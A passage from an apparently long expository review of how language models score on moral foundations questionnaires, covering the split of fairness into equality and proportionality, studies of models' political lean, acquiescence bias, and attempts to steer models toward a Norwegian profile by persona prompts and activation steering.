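They also examined which foundations group together. In an American sample, care and equality formed one group, while proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity formed the other. The groups were the same in Ireland and New Zealand. In Peru, equality grouped with purity, and in the other 16 nations all six foundations formed a single group. Under the old questionnaire, fairness is classed as individualizing everywhere, but even in the United States that label fits only the equality part of fairness.

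### Two targets with the same average

Suppose the developer wants her model to value fairness and chooses an average of 4 out of 5 across the two scales. She could set equality at 5 and proportionality at 3, or the reverse. If she reports only the average, the two targets look identical.

To reach the first target, a model has to give the top rating to every equality item, including the statement that people should share a reward equally when some worked harder. That target favours giving each colleague $3,000. The second favours dividing the bonus by hours. The Study 2 coefficients give a rough idea of the political difference. A person with the second profile would be expected to place herself further right than a person with the first by

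2 × 0.57 + 2 × 0.30 = 1.74 points

on the ten-point scale, if their other four scores were the same. The first target would suit many people on the left and the second many on the right. The coefficients come from people, though, and a model that matches a profile on the questionnaire may not share the politics that usually go with it.

Setting both scores at 4 would not let her avoid the choice, because people do not rate the two ideas equally. Proportionality averaged higher than equality in all 19 nations, by between 0.57 points (Switzerland) and 1.24 (Nigeria). The average of the national scores is 3.00 for equality and 3.90 for proportionality. A target of 4 on both would therefore move in the left-wing direction, by putting equality a full point above average and leaving proportionality close to it.

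### What the old fairness score measured

Many developers and researchers still use the 30-item MFQ, so it matters whether its fairness score mixes equality and proportionality evenly. The items suggest that it does not. Two of them, the one about whether some people were treated differently from others and the one about rich children's inheritances, lean toward equality. The other four concern unfair conduct, denied rights, fair laws and justice in general, and supporters of either idea could agree with them. No item mentions effort, merit or contribution.

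In Study 3, the old fairness score correlated at 0.33 with equality and 0.20 with proportionality, so it was closer to equality but not strongly related to either. It correlated more strongly with the new care score, at 0.45. Someone who scores high on the old scale may simply be concerned about people being mistreated.

The lean also differs between countries. The supplement gives the correlation between each new statement and the old fairness score for 494 Americans and 346 Indians. The table averages these correlations over the six statements kept for each scale.

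| Average correlation with the old fairness score | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Equality items | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Proportionality items | 0.05 | 0.18 |

In the United States, the old fairness score correlated with equality and hardly at all with proportionality. In India, it correlated slightly more with proportionality. This may partly explain why liberals score higher on fairness in American studies, since the old scale gave conservatives few chances to express the kind of fairness they tend to emphasize.

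The old score also barely predicted how someone would divide a bonus. Among the Americans, it correlated −0.01 with giving the most to the largest contributors and 0.12 with giving everyone the same.

A target set on the old scale therefore doesn't specify how to divide the bonus. For example, a model could match the Norwegian fairness average that Andersen and Dichas used and favour either division. A high fairness target may also move a model toward equality without the developer intending it, at least if the model's answers follow the American pattern. She can avoid this ambiguity by setting separate targets on the MFQ-2, but then has to decide how much weight to give each kind of fairness.

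### What language models score on the two scales

In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy gave the MFQ-2 to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B), and Mistral NeMo (12B) from Mistral AI and NVIDIA. The table shows the average equality score, and then the average proportionality score, over 100 repetitions in each language.

| Language | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 | Mistral NeMo |
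|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.99 / 4.42 | 2.79 / 4.18 | 2.67 / 3.98 | 2.70 / 3.11 |
| French | 2.38 / 4.74 | 2.69 / 4.02 | 2.23 / 3.82 | 3.02 / 3.78 |
| Spanish | 2.11 / 2.96 | 2.37 / 3.48 | 2.62 / 2.58 | 2.28 / 3.10 |
| Russian | 3.14 / 4.77 | 2.52 / 4.30 | 2.16 / 3.76 | 2.63 / 3.75 |
| Arabic | 2.50 / 2.62 | 3.46 / 3.70 | 1.33 / 2.81 | 1.72 / 1.86 |
| Farsi | 2.89 / 3.49 | 3.45 / 4.01 | 2.42 / 3.49 | 2.66 / 3.38 |
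| Chinese | 2.88 / 3.61 | 2.56 / 3.57 | 1.70 / 2.49 | 2.54 / 2.85 |
| Japanese | 2.67 / 3.50 | 2.84 / 4.55 | 3.29 / 3.54 | 2.68 / 3.23 |

Proportionality is higher than equality in 31 of the 32 cases. The exception is Llama 3.1 in Spanish, where the two are almost equal. Every nation in Study 2 has the same order, so the order alone is not a sign of conservatism. In English, however, the difference is 1.31 to 1.43 points for three of the models, larger than in any of the 19 nations. On this pair of scores, those models lean in the direction associated with the political right, contrary to the expectation that chatbots score like liberals on every foundation.

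Language has a large effect on scores. GPT-4o-mini scored 2.37 on equality in Spanish and 3.46 in Arabic, and a developer who checks her target only in English could miss a change of that size. The direction of the change also differed between models. GPT-4o-mini scored higher in Arabic than in English, while Llama 3.1 scored much lower.

Aksoy also compared the models with 100 human respondents in each of six languages. All four models differed significantly from people on equality, with GPT-4o-mini the closest. On proportionality, all but GPT-3.5-Turbo differed significantly. But 100 runs of one model show only how much that model's answers vary, so they are not equivalent to a sample of 100 people. The scores may also have been affected by the instructions, which told the models not to write negative sentences about the subject. This could discourage the answer "does not describe me at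 all".

The split also makes a model's individualizing–binding gap depend on which fairness score the researcher uses. In English, GPT-4o-mini averaged 4.90 on care and 3.69 across loyalty, authority and purity. The gap is 0.16 if equality (2.79) replaces the old fairness score and 0.85 if proportionality (4.18) does. The same answers can therefore make the model look nearly balanced or clearly individualizing. A researcher who reports a gap from the MFQ-2 needs to state which scores it uses.

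All four of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since released newer ones. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten American and ten Chinese models on the MFQ-2, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The researchers ran the questionnaire 20 times in each condition and compared the answers with those of the 515 Americans and 517 Chinese from Study 1c. They first adjusted for any general tendency to give high or low ratings, so the comparison measured which statements each respondent favoured over others.

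All 20 models answered more like the Americans than like the Chinese, and the Chinese models were no closer to the Chinese participants than the American models were. Part of this could come from the questionnaire, since the average Chinese answers also resembled individual Americans slightly more than individual Chinese. But Haslett and colleagues found that every model tilted significantly more toward the Americans than those averages did. Their similarity measure covers all 36 items together, so a model could resemble Americans overall and still favour either way of dividing the bonus.

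## Whether language models score like liberals by default

A developer who wants to steer a model toward a target profile needs to know the model's default profile. Steering toward the moderate average would move the model to the right if its default resembles the profile of liberals, and to the left if it resembles that of conservatives. Researchers have reported liberal defaults, conservative defaults and no consistent lean. They tested different models in different ways and used "liberal-leaning" to mean different things.

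### Three meanings of a liberal-leaning profile

A profile may count as liberal because its care and fairness scores are high, because the gap between its individualizing and binding scores is wide, or because its five scores together are close to the liberal average. The distinction rarely matters for people, since the average liberal fits all three descriptions, but a model can fit one and not the others.

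The table shows three invented profiles and the average libertarian profile from the YourMorals data. The last two columns give each profile's simple distance from the liberal and conservative averages in the same data, on the 0–5 scale.

| Profile | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Gap | Distance from liberals | Distance from conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High on everything | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
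| Maximum care and fairness | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.80 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| "3" to every question | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.00 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Average libertarian | 2.73 | 3.09 | 2.25 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The model that scores high on everything has higher care and fairness scores than the average liberal but is closer to conservatives because its binding scores are also high. The model with maximum care and fairness has almost the same gap as liberals (1.84) and is still slightly closer to conservatives. Libertarians are closer to liberals, even though they score lower on care than conservatives.

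A model that answers "3" to every question shows no moral preference, but its scores are very close to the conservative average because conservatives score nearly the same on all five foundations. A model that gives nearly the same answer to every question can therefore look conservative.

Some researchers use a looser version of the first meaning and ask only whether a model scores highest on care and fairness. This test is weak because moderates, libertarians and the average Norwegian also score higher on care and fairness than on any binding foundation.

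### GPT-3 and PaLM

In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave the MFQ to four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM. They asked each question 50 times and kept the most common answer. They compared each model with liberals, moderates and conservatives in three samples: volunteers at Project Implicit, American students and South Korean students.

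Their measure adds up the absolute differences on the five foundations, so a smaller number means a closer match. The table gives the results for the American students, then the closest of all nine groups.

| Model | American liberals | American moderates | American conservatives | Closest of the nine groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci3 | 3.87 | 2.62 | 2.90 | Korean moderates (1.82) |
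| GPT-3 DaVinci2 | 4.83 | 2.98 | 2.57 | Project Implicit conservatives (1.23) |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.53 | 3.75 | 4.10 | Korean conservatives (3.50) |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 7.37 | 4.52 | 2.60 | American conservatives (2.60) |
| PaLM | 4.38 | 1.53 | 2.10 | Korean conservatives (0.90) |

Four of the five models came closest to a conservative group, but PaLM was almost as close to Korean moderates (0.93). When compared only with the American students, three of the five models were closest to moderates. The firmer result is that every model was further from American liberals than from American moderates or conservatives.

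DaVinci2 scored like liberals in one sense but not in another. It scored highest on care and fairness and lowest on authority, which seems liberal, but its scores were so close together that the nearest group was conservative.

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested whether the default depended on context by placing 50 random passages of book dialogue before the questions. PaLM's scores stayed fairly steady, while DaVinci2's were steady on fairness and loyalty but varied more on care and authority. The language of the questionnaire has a larger effect, as Aksoy's MFQ-2 results suggested. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave models the MFQ in six languages and found relatively high care scores in most of them, but scores on the other four foundations varied considerably, so a model's default profile is specific to the language tested.

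When the researchers told DaVinci2 that it was politically conservative, its scores moved further from those of real conservatives, mainly because its fairness score fell. They suggest that the model had learned a caricature of conservatism from its training text.

### Seven commercial models in 2025

Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about newer models in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4, DeepSeek R1, a Mistral model and Perplexity's Sonar Large. The title quotes Haidt's reply when they emailed him their early results.

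They described the five foundations to each model instead of using the MFQ, and asked the model to rank them by importance in its own ethical reasoning and to divide 100% among them. All seven models put care first and fairness second. GPT-4o, Llama, Gemini and Perplexity put purity third, while Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek put it last.

In these rankings, the models put care and fairness on top, but so do moderates. The method also relies on models' descriptions of themselves, which can draw on training text about moral foundations theory. GPT-4o, for example, cited Haidt's research when it explained its answer.

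Neuman and colleagues also gave the models twelve established scales of political ideology. On average, the models scored 13% more liberal than they estimated a typical American adult would. GPT-4o and Perplexity leaned furthest left, and Gemini showed no measurable lean. Gemini had also ranked care and fairness first, so that ranking does not guarantee liberal answers on the political scales.

### Four models compared with real liberals and conservatives

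Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, directly compared models' answers with human answers to the same kind of questionnaire, taken from the 2009 study by Graham and colleagues. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and an uncensored version of Vicuna, an open model built on Meta's LLaMA.

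Each model answered under three conditions. In the default condition, the prompt explained only how to use the rating scale. In the role-play condition, it also told the model to answer from the perspective of a liberal or a conservative, without emphasizing this. In the persona condition, the model received a short biography. The researchers wrote 14 liberal and 14 conservative biographies from traits the Pew Research Center had found common in each group. One conservative persona was a 61-year-old Protestant who owned a struggling hardware store in a small Iowa town. One liberal persona was a 35-year-old atheist urban planner in Seattle who had just been promoted.

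The default answers were higher than every human comparison group's average on every foundation. The table shows the differences in points, with the four models pooled. The last row is the models' individualizing–binding gap minus each group's.

| Foundation | Models minus liberals | Models minus conservatives | Nearer group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.18 | 0.73 | Liberals |
| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.97 | Liberals |
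| Loyalty | 0.95 | 0.66 | Conservatives |
| Authority | 1.30 | 0.48 | Conservatives |
| Purity | 1.70 | 0.65 | Conservatives |
| Individualizing–binding gap | −1.08 | 0.25 | Conservatives |

To get the gap's difference from liberals, average the models' excess on care and fairness and subtract their average excess on the binding foundations:

(0.18 + 0.29) / 2 − (0.95 + 1.30 + 1.70) / 3 = −1.08

The models' gap was therefore 1.08 points narrower than liberals' and 0.25 points wider than conservatives'. Their simple distance was 2.4 from the liberal average and 1.6 from the conservative one. The models look liberal on their high care and fairness scores alone, but closer to conservative on the gap or the distance. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues concluded that the models had no consistent lean in either direction.

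The default answers also resembled the ones the models gave when playing a conservative. The two sets differed significantly only on fairness, where the default was 0.34 points higher. Playing a liberal changed the answers much more, lowering purity by 1.67 points and authority by 1.59, but left care almost unchanged.

The role-play and persona answers departed from the real groups' answers in different ways. The next table gives the models' average minus that of the group they were imitating. The sizes of these differences come from the study, and their signs follow from combining its comparisons between models and people with its comparisons between prompts.

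| Foundation | Liberal role-play | Liberal personas | Conservative role-play | Conservative personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Loyalty | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Authority | −0.29 | −0.54 | 0.44 | 1.38 |
| Purity | 0.03 | −0.15 | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Individualizing–binding gap | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.14 | −0.88 |

A plain instruction to answer as a liberal produced scores fairly close to those of real liberals. The conservative instruction was less accurate, with all five scores between 0.44 and 0.80 points too high. Because they were all too high, the gap was still nearly right. The liberal gap is 1.33 points wider than the conservative gap in the human data and 1.37 points wider in the role-play answers.

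The biographies exaggerated the difference between liberals and conservatives. The gap differed by 2.60 points between liberal and conservative personas, almost twice as much as between real liberals and conservatives. The conservative personas went furthest beyond real conservatives on purity (d = 2.30) and authority (d = 2.64). These effect sizes are large partly because the persona answers varied little, which makes the standard deviation in the formula for d small. But the raw differences are also large. On purity, the conservative personas scored 1.38 points above real conservatives, who scored only 1.04 points above real liberals.

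Smith-Vaniz and colleagues interpret these results as stereotyping. Human participants who answered as a "typical conservative" also exaggerated the real differences. A developer who describes a conservative customer in a persona prompt may therefore get a more extreme profile than one who only asks for conservative answers.

The size of the default differences is uncertain because the worked example in the prompt used a scale from 0 to 5, while the study scored answers from 1 to 6. If the human and model answers used different numbering, every score would be off by one point, but the gap would not change.

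The human averages also seem to combine relevance and agreement items, because the difference of 1.04 on purity is about halfway between the 0.69 and 1.41 that Graham and colleagues found for the two kinds of item. The paper describes giving the models agreement statements, so some of the difference between models and people could come from the items.

### How a habit of agreeing changes a profile

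Smith-Vaniz and colleagues suggest that their models may simply tend to agree with any statement, which is known as acquiescence bias. This bias wouldn't change the individualizing–binding gap if it raised all five scores equally, but a score already near the top of the scale has little room to rise.

Suppose a model has the moral opinions of the average liberal but gives the maximum answer, 5, on a fraction w of the questions regardless of their content. Its expected score on each foundation is then

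observed score = (1 − w) × opinion + w × 5

With w = 0.5, the YourMorals averages for liberals change as follows.

| Foundation | Liberal average | Same opinions with the habit | Conservative average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.68 | 4.34 | 3.03 |
| Fairness | 3.76 | 4.38 | 3.02 |
| Loyalty | 2.14 | 3.57 | 3.12 |
| Authority | 2.12 | 3.56 | 3.32 |
| Purity | 1.37 | 3.19 | 3.00 |
| Individualizing–binding gap | 1.84 | 0.92 | −0.12 |

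Care rises by 0.66 points and purity by 1.82, which halves the gap between them. The model now scores higher than both liberals and conservatives on every foundation. It is closer to liberals on care and fairness and to conservatives on the other three, as in the default answers that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues collected. Overall, it is closer to conservatives, although its opinions are liberal by construction.

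The example's gap is about halfway between those of the two groups, while the real models' gap was close to that of conservatives. Matching the real models would require a stronger habit or less liberal underlying opinions than in the example.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also provides evidence against a general habit of agreeing. Braun asked five models the same questions in several forms. One form offered two neutral options, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. Others asked whether the model agreed, or disagreed, that the clause was valid. A model with a habit of agreeing should accept the claim more often when asked whether it agrees.

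In English, all five models gave more negative answers when asked whether they agreed with a claim than when asked in the neutral form. GPT-4o, for example, chose the negative option for 1,265 of 3,394 questions in the neutral form, but answered "no" to 1,977 when asked whether it agreed. Four of the five also answered "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then meant accepting the claim. The models seemed to favour the word "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

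Braun's questions were about legal texts, and most had a correct answer. A model may behave differently when it rates a moral statement on a six-point scale, so his results don't rule out the explanation for the MFQ scores. A direct test would have a model rate each MFQ statement and its opposite. If the model agrees both that a soldier should obey an order he disagrees with and that he should refuse it, its ratings don't reflect a view about authority.

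### Models as judges of wrongdoing

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a test less open to this problem. Each vignette describes a short scene in which someone violates a single foundation or, in some cases, only a social convention. In a loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. In an authority scene, a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders. The respondent rates how wrong the behaviour is, from 0 to 4.

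Kirgis gave the 116 scenes to 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, and compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative American sample. The models ranked the scenes in roughly the same order as people did, but on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty (which the scenes include as a sixth foundation) as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less serious.

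A habit of giving high ratings would have raised scores on all the foundations, but some were higher than the average American's and others were lower. This pattern is the best evidence among these studies for a liberal lean in the second sense, a wide gap between individualizing and binding concerns. Because the comparison is with the average American, it doesn't show whether the models were close to liberals or more extreme than them.

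The largest difference was on loyalty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train their models to value. For example, an employee who truthfully reveals his company's bad results is being disloyal to it. If Kirgis is right, a low loyalty rating may reflect a concern with honesty that liberals and conservatives share.

For almost every company, the larger and more capable models scored further to the liberal side of the human average. This may help explain why Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found no consistent lean, since GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were among their makers' smaller models. The tests also differ, since models rate their agreement with general principles in one and judge particular acts in the other. Kirgis cites earlier research that found models inconsistent between the two.

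### Tests published in 2026

*PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models, including versions of Claude and Grok, on ten political traits in role-played conversations. The models averaged 16.4 out of 20 on the liberal traits and 9.34 on the conservative ones. Their low scores included 6.14 for deference to authority and 7.12 for attachment to tradition, both of which the authority foundation covers. They scored 16.35 on collective responsibility, which the benchmark counts as liberal. A model can therefore score high on duties to a group and still score low on the kind of group morality that the MFQ measures.

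In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5. They described two people by one act each and asked which person was morally better. They used about 1,700 such choices per model to give each of 229 acts an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Every act started at 1,000 and gained points when the model preferred the person who had done it.

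Averaged over the ten models, authority acts rated highest (1,019), followed by loyalty (1,009), fairness (1,005), care (994) and purity (972). Authority came first in eight models and loyalty in the other two.

This ranking looks conservative, apart from purity, but it doesn't show how much weight the models give each foundation. The acts include both good and bad ones, so a model that gives great weight to care should rate a rescue very high and torture very low, and the two ratings cancel out in the average for care. The average also depends on which acts the researchers collected. If the care acts include more severe wrongs than the authority acts, care will have a lower average even in a model that gives it the most weight.

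These two studies cover newer models than the MFQ comparisons, but neither measures a foundation profile. PoliticsBench provides evidence of a liberal lean in political role-play, and the Elo averages aren't evidence either way.

### Possible causes of a liberal lean

Neuman and colleagues suggest four overlapping causes. Training text comes disproportionately from urban, educated, Western writers. The people who rate model answers tend to favor ones that use inclusive language and avoid harm. Academic ethics focuses on universal principles close to care and fairness. Safety training discourages controversial answers, and arguments from authority or purity are more likely to cause controversy. The team based this list partly on the models' own explanations, although a model has no record of where its answers came from.

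The political lean of training text is hard to judge from a model's answers alone. Abdulhai and colleagues infer from GPT-3's and PaLM's scores that the text might be slightly conservative, while Neuman and colleagues infer that it leans liberal. Both inferences are based on the models' scores rather than an analysis of the text. Abdulhai and colleagues also suggest that GPT-3's training data may have included completed moral foundations questionnaires, mostly from conservatives.

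**Human raters** may have affected the scores of DaVinci3, which Abdulhai and colleagues believed OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Its scores were about one point closer to those of liberal American students than DaVinci2's were, and 0.3 points further from those of conservative students. When compared with Project Implicit volunteers, DaVinci3 was no closer to liberals than DaVinci2 but 1.5 points further from conservatives. Both results are consistent with a shift away from conservative scores, but OpenAI may have changed more than the use of human feedback between the two versions.

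The effect of fine-tuning as a whole, including safety training, is easier to study when a company publishes both the base and fine-tuned versions of a model. Neuman and colleagues compared the two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B) on the twelve ideology scales. The fine-tuned version scored 11% more liberal on average.

Most of that figure comes from one scale, which measures sexism. The base model strongly agreed with every statement on it, and the fine-tuned model disagreed with all of them, a change of 95% of the scale's range. Without that scale, the average shift is 3%. On four of the other scales the fine-tuned model scored more conservative, and on the Pew ideology scale both versions got the most liberal score possible. The base model also strongly agreed with most statements on a right-wing authoritarianism scale. Fine-tuning may therefore have made the model less likely to agree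 with provocative statements in general, as well as changing its politics.

Kirgis found that models from the same company tended to have similar profiles. Each company's fine-tuning could explain this, but so could its choice of training text, and he does not claim to have identified the cause. In his data, models that rated care violations severely also tended to rate authority and purity violations severely, which he attributes to the companies' efforts to prevent toxic output. If he is right, some safety training may raise scores on the binding foundations along with care, instead of widening the gap between them.

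A clearer test would give the full MFQ to one model after each stage of its training. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues had part of what this test needs, an uncensored Vicuna model without the extensive safeguards of the commercial models. But their statistical comparisons pool its answers with those of the other three models, so they don't show whether its profile differed.

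## Steering a model toward a chosen profile by prompt or by training

Andersen and Dichas tried to move models from their default profiles toward the average answers of the 1,282 Norwegians in their sample. On the Norwegian form's 6–36 scale, those averages are 26.7 for care, 27.0 for fairness, 21.6 for loyalty, 22.0 for authority and 20.0 for purity. They tried a persona prompt and activation steering, but only the persona prompt brought the models closer to the averages in a usable way.

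### Which models answered the questions

They tested six fairly small models with published weights (1.5 to 14 billion parameters). Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B passed the attention check. An older Qwen model failed, as did both NorMistral models, which specialize in Norwegian. Without the check, the failing models' near-average scores could have made them look the most Norwegian of the six.

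Whether a model passes can depend on how the scale is numbered. Qwen3-8B passed with 99% probability when 1 was the low end of the scale, but with only about 30% when 1 was the high end, probably because it was responding to the digits and not to the labels beside them. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B passed with either numbering, so Andersen and Dichas averaged these models' scores over the two versions.

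The passing models had different starting profiles. Gemma 4 scored 33.0 on care and 33.3 on fairness, about six points above the Norwegians on each, and was close to them on the binding foundations. Its individualizing–binding gap was about twice theirs. Qwen3-14B exceeded them by less on care and fairness but scored 26.7 on purity, nearly seven points above them. Moving toward this target therefore means lowering the care and fairness scores for Gemma 4 and mainly the purity score for Qwen3-14B.

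### What the distance measures

Andersen and Dichas measured progress with d², the squared Mahalanobis distance from the Norwegian average, which gives less weight to departures that are common among people. When each score is judged separately, a model 5 points from the average on purity has a d² of 1.0, and a model 5 points from the average on fairness has a d² of 1.7, because Norwegians vary less on fairness. Gemma 4 scores high on both care and fairness, as many Norwegians do, and those two scores alone give it a d² of only about 3.1.

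For comparison, the Norwegian respondents' average d² from their own mean is 5, because there are five scores. The last two columns of the table give the share of Norwegians who would be closer to the average than the model is, assuming their scores are roughly normally distributed.

| Model | Default d² | d² with the Nordic persona | Reduction | Norwegians closer, default | Norwegians closer, persona |
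|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.65 | 2.05 | 44% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.26 | 2.37 | 62% | 72% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B (normal scale only) | 11.59 | 2.69 | 77% | 96% | 25% |

Before any steering, Gemma 4 was closer to the Norwegian average than most Norwegians are. The reductions also look larger in d², a squared distance, than they would in d, where 44%, 62% and 77% become 25%, 38% and 52%.

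Reversing the scale changed the distance more than the persona did. Gemma 4's default d² was 5.42 with the normal scale and 2.80 with the reversed one, a difference of 2.6. The persona lowered its averaged d² by 1.6. For Qwen3-14B, the corresponding changes were 4.6 and 3.9. Andersen and Dichas could not tell which version was closer to the model's real profile. Averaging the two is reasonable if the bias is equally strong in both directions, which they assumed but could not check.

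### Personas that describe the answer

Before trying the Nordic persona, Andersen and Dichas checked that prompts could move the scores. The individualizing persona cared deeply that nobody should suffer needlessly and that everyone should be treated fairly. The binding persona put loyalty, tradition and institutions first.

They compared the two runs with a single number, the contrast. It is the individualizing average minus the binding average under the individualizing persona, minus the same difference under the binding persona. The contrast was 32.6 points for Gemma 4, 21.9 for Qwen3-14B and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B. Among the three failing models, it was about 11.5 for the larger NorMistral and only 1.8 and 0.4 for the other two.

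Averaged over six items, the contrasts in the passing models are 3.3 to 5.4 points on the answer scale, while American liberals and conservatives at YourMorals differ by 1.96. A few sentences about values can therefore move a small model much further than the difference between real political groups, as the conservative biographies of Smith-Vaniz and colleagues also did. It is easy to move a model in the chosen direction with a prompt, but harder to move it by the right amount.

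Naming an ethical theory in the prompt can also change a model's scores. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers told models to reason as utilitarians, deontologists or virtue ethicists and then gave them the MFQ. GPT-4o's profile changed considerably, most of all under the utilitarian prompt, while Claude 3 Haiku's hardly changed.

### How neutral is the Nordic persona?

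The persona that reduced d² is a randomly selected adult Norwegian who is probably somewhat better educated than average, grew up in a Nordic welfare society, answers honestly and attentively, and has a moderate moral worldview typical of the Norwegian population. The persona description contains no scores and doesn't name the foundations.

Andersen and Dichas found it striking that so little information brought three models so much closer to people whose answers they had never been shown. But the word "moderate" partly indicates what the scores should be. Gemma 4's care and fairness scores were near the top of the scale, while the Norwegian averages all lie between 20 and 27, near the middle. Any instruction to avoid extreme answers would bring Gemma 4's scores closer to those averages, even without any knowledge of Norway.

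The published averages, standard deviations and correlations imply that a model that answered "4" on the 1–6 scale to every question would have a d² of about 2.0, the same as Gemma 4 with the persona. Such a model would fail the attention check, because it would rate skill at mathematics as relevant to morality, so the steered models were doing more than this. But a d² of 2 is no evidence that a model has learned how Norwegians rank the foundations.

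The persona also told the model to answer attentively, which may have affected the check itself. With this instruction in the prompt, Qwen3-8B's probability of passing with the reversed scale rose from about 30% to about 98%. Andersen and Dichas connect this increase to earlier warnings that questionnaires written for people may not measure anything stable in a model. For Qwen3-8B, at least, the default profile is hard to determine because the model did not reliably follow the questions without a respondent persona.

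The persona also mentions the respondents' higher education, a feature of the same sample that Andersen and Dichas then used to judge it. They had no second Norwegian sample to test it on. Useful controls would be a persona described only as "moderate", with no mention of Norway, and another that mentions Norway without describing anyone's views.

### Pushing on the activations

For activation steering, Andersen and Dichas built each vector from one pair of sentences and added five times that vector at layer 15. The table shows the results for Gemma 4, using the normal scale throughout, and gives the gap per item for comparison with earlier figures.

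| Push | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Gap | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 1.84 | 5.42 |
| Toward loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | −0.56 | 5.67 |
| Toward betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 0.69 | 1.87 |
| Individualizing | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 | −0.03 | 8.34 |
| Binding | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 | −0.38 | 8.65 |
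| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 0.94 | 0 |

The push toward loyalty raised loyalty by 5.7 points, but it also raised purity by about as much and authority by more than 8 points. The push toward betrayal raised loyalty by a point when it should have lowered it. The individualizing push lowered care and raised all three binding scores, the opposite of what was intended.

Comparing the loyalty and betrayal runs helps explain this. Half the difference between their scores is the part of the effect that depends on the steering direction. It is about +2.4 for loyalty, +2.5 for authority, +2.2 for purity, and −1.4 each for care and fairness. The vector therefore shifted the model from the individualizing foundations toward the binding ones in general, rather than toward loyalty specifically. The rest of the effect was the same in both runs. It lowered care and fairness by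 more than 6 points and raised the binding scores by 3 to 6, which brought the five scores closer together.

The distance d² captures little of this. The loyalty push reversed the order of Gemma 4's foundations and moved its gap from the American liberal average to well past the conservative one, but d² hardly changed. The betrayal push produced the lowest d² in the table, lower even than the persona's, by flattening the profile, so a developer who looked only at d² would choose the betrayal vector.

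The two Qwen3 models did worse. The loyalty vector left their five scores within 0.13 points of one another. The binding vector lowered Qwen3-14B's scores to about 7, almost the minimum, and raised its d² from 9.0 to 38.4.

Andersen and Dichas leave open the possibility that activation steering can work. They used the same layer in models with 28 to 42 layers, and chose the steering strength from a trial on a single model that had failed the attention check. The two sentences in a pair may have differed in tone as well as moral content. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* steered 14 models with vectors built from about 200 scenarios per foundation and got better results.

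### How far ordinary personas move a profile

Users may also ask a chatbot to adopt a persona for reasons unrelated to morality. Costa and colleagues measured how much this changes MFQ scores. They gave each of 15 models 100 personas from an existing collection and asked every question ten times per persona, for a total of 30,000 requests per model.

The study defines **moral susceptibility** as how much the answers differ between personas. It is the standard deviation of the 100 personas' average answers to each item, averaged over the 30 items. **Moral robustness** is how steady the answers are within a persona. It is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the ten repeated answers, taken over all personas and items.

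Susceptibility, or how far the typical item moved from one persona to another, ranged from 0.66 points for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a scale of 0 to 5. Robustness varied far more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 108, meaning its repeated answers had an average standard deviation of less than 0.01, while DeepSeek V3 scored 3.3, a standard deviation of about 0.3.

A few personas changed the profile drastically. The table gives averages over the models, per item.

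| Prompt | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| Persona 25 | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 | −0.41 |
| Persona 75 | 4.12 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 3.18 | 3.03 | 0.74 |
| Persona 86 | 2.91 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.02 | 1.78 |

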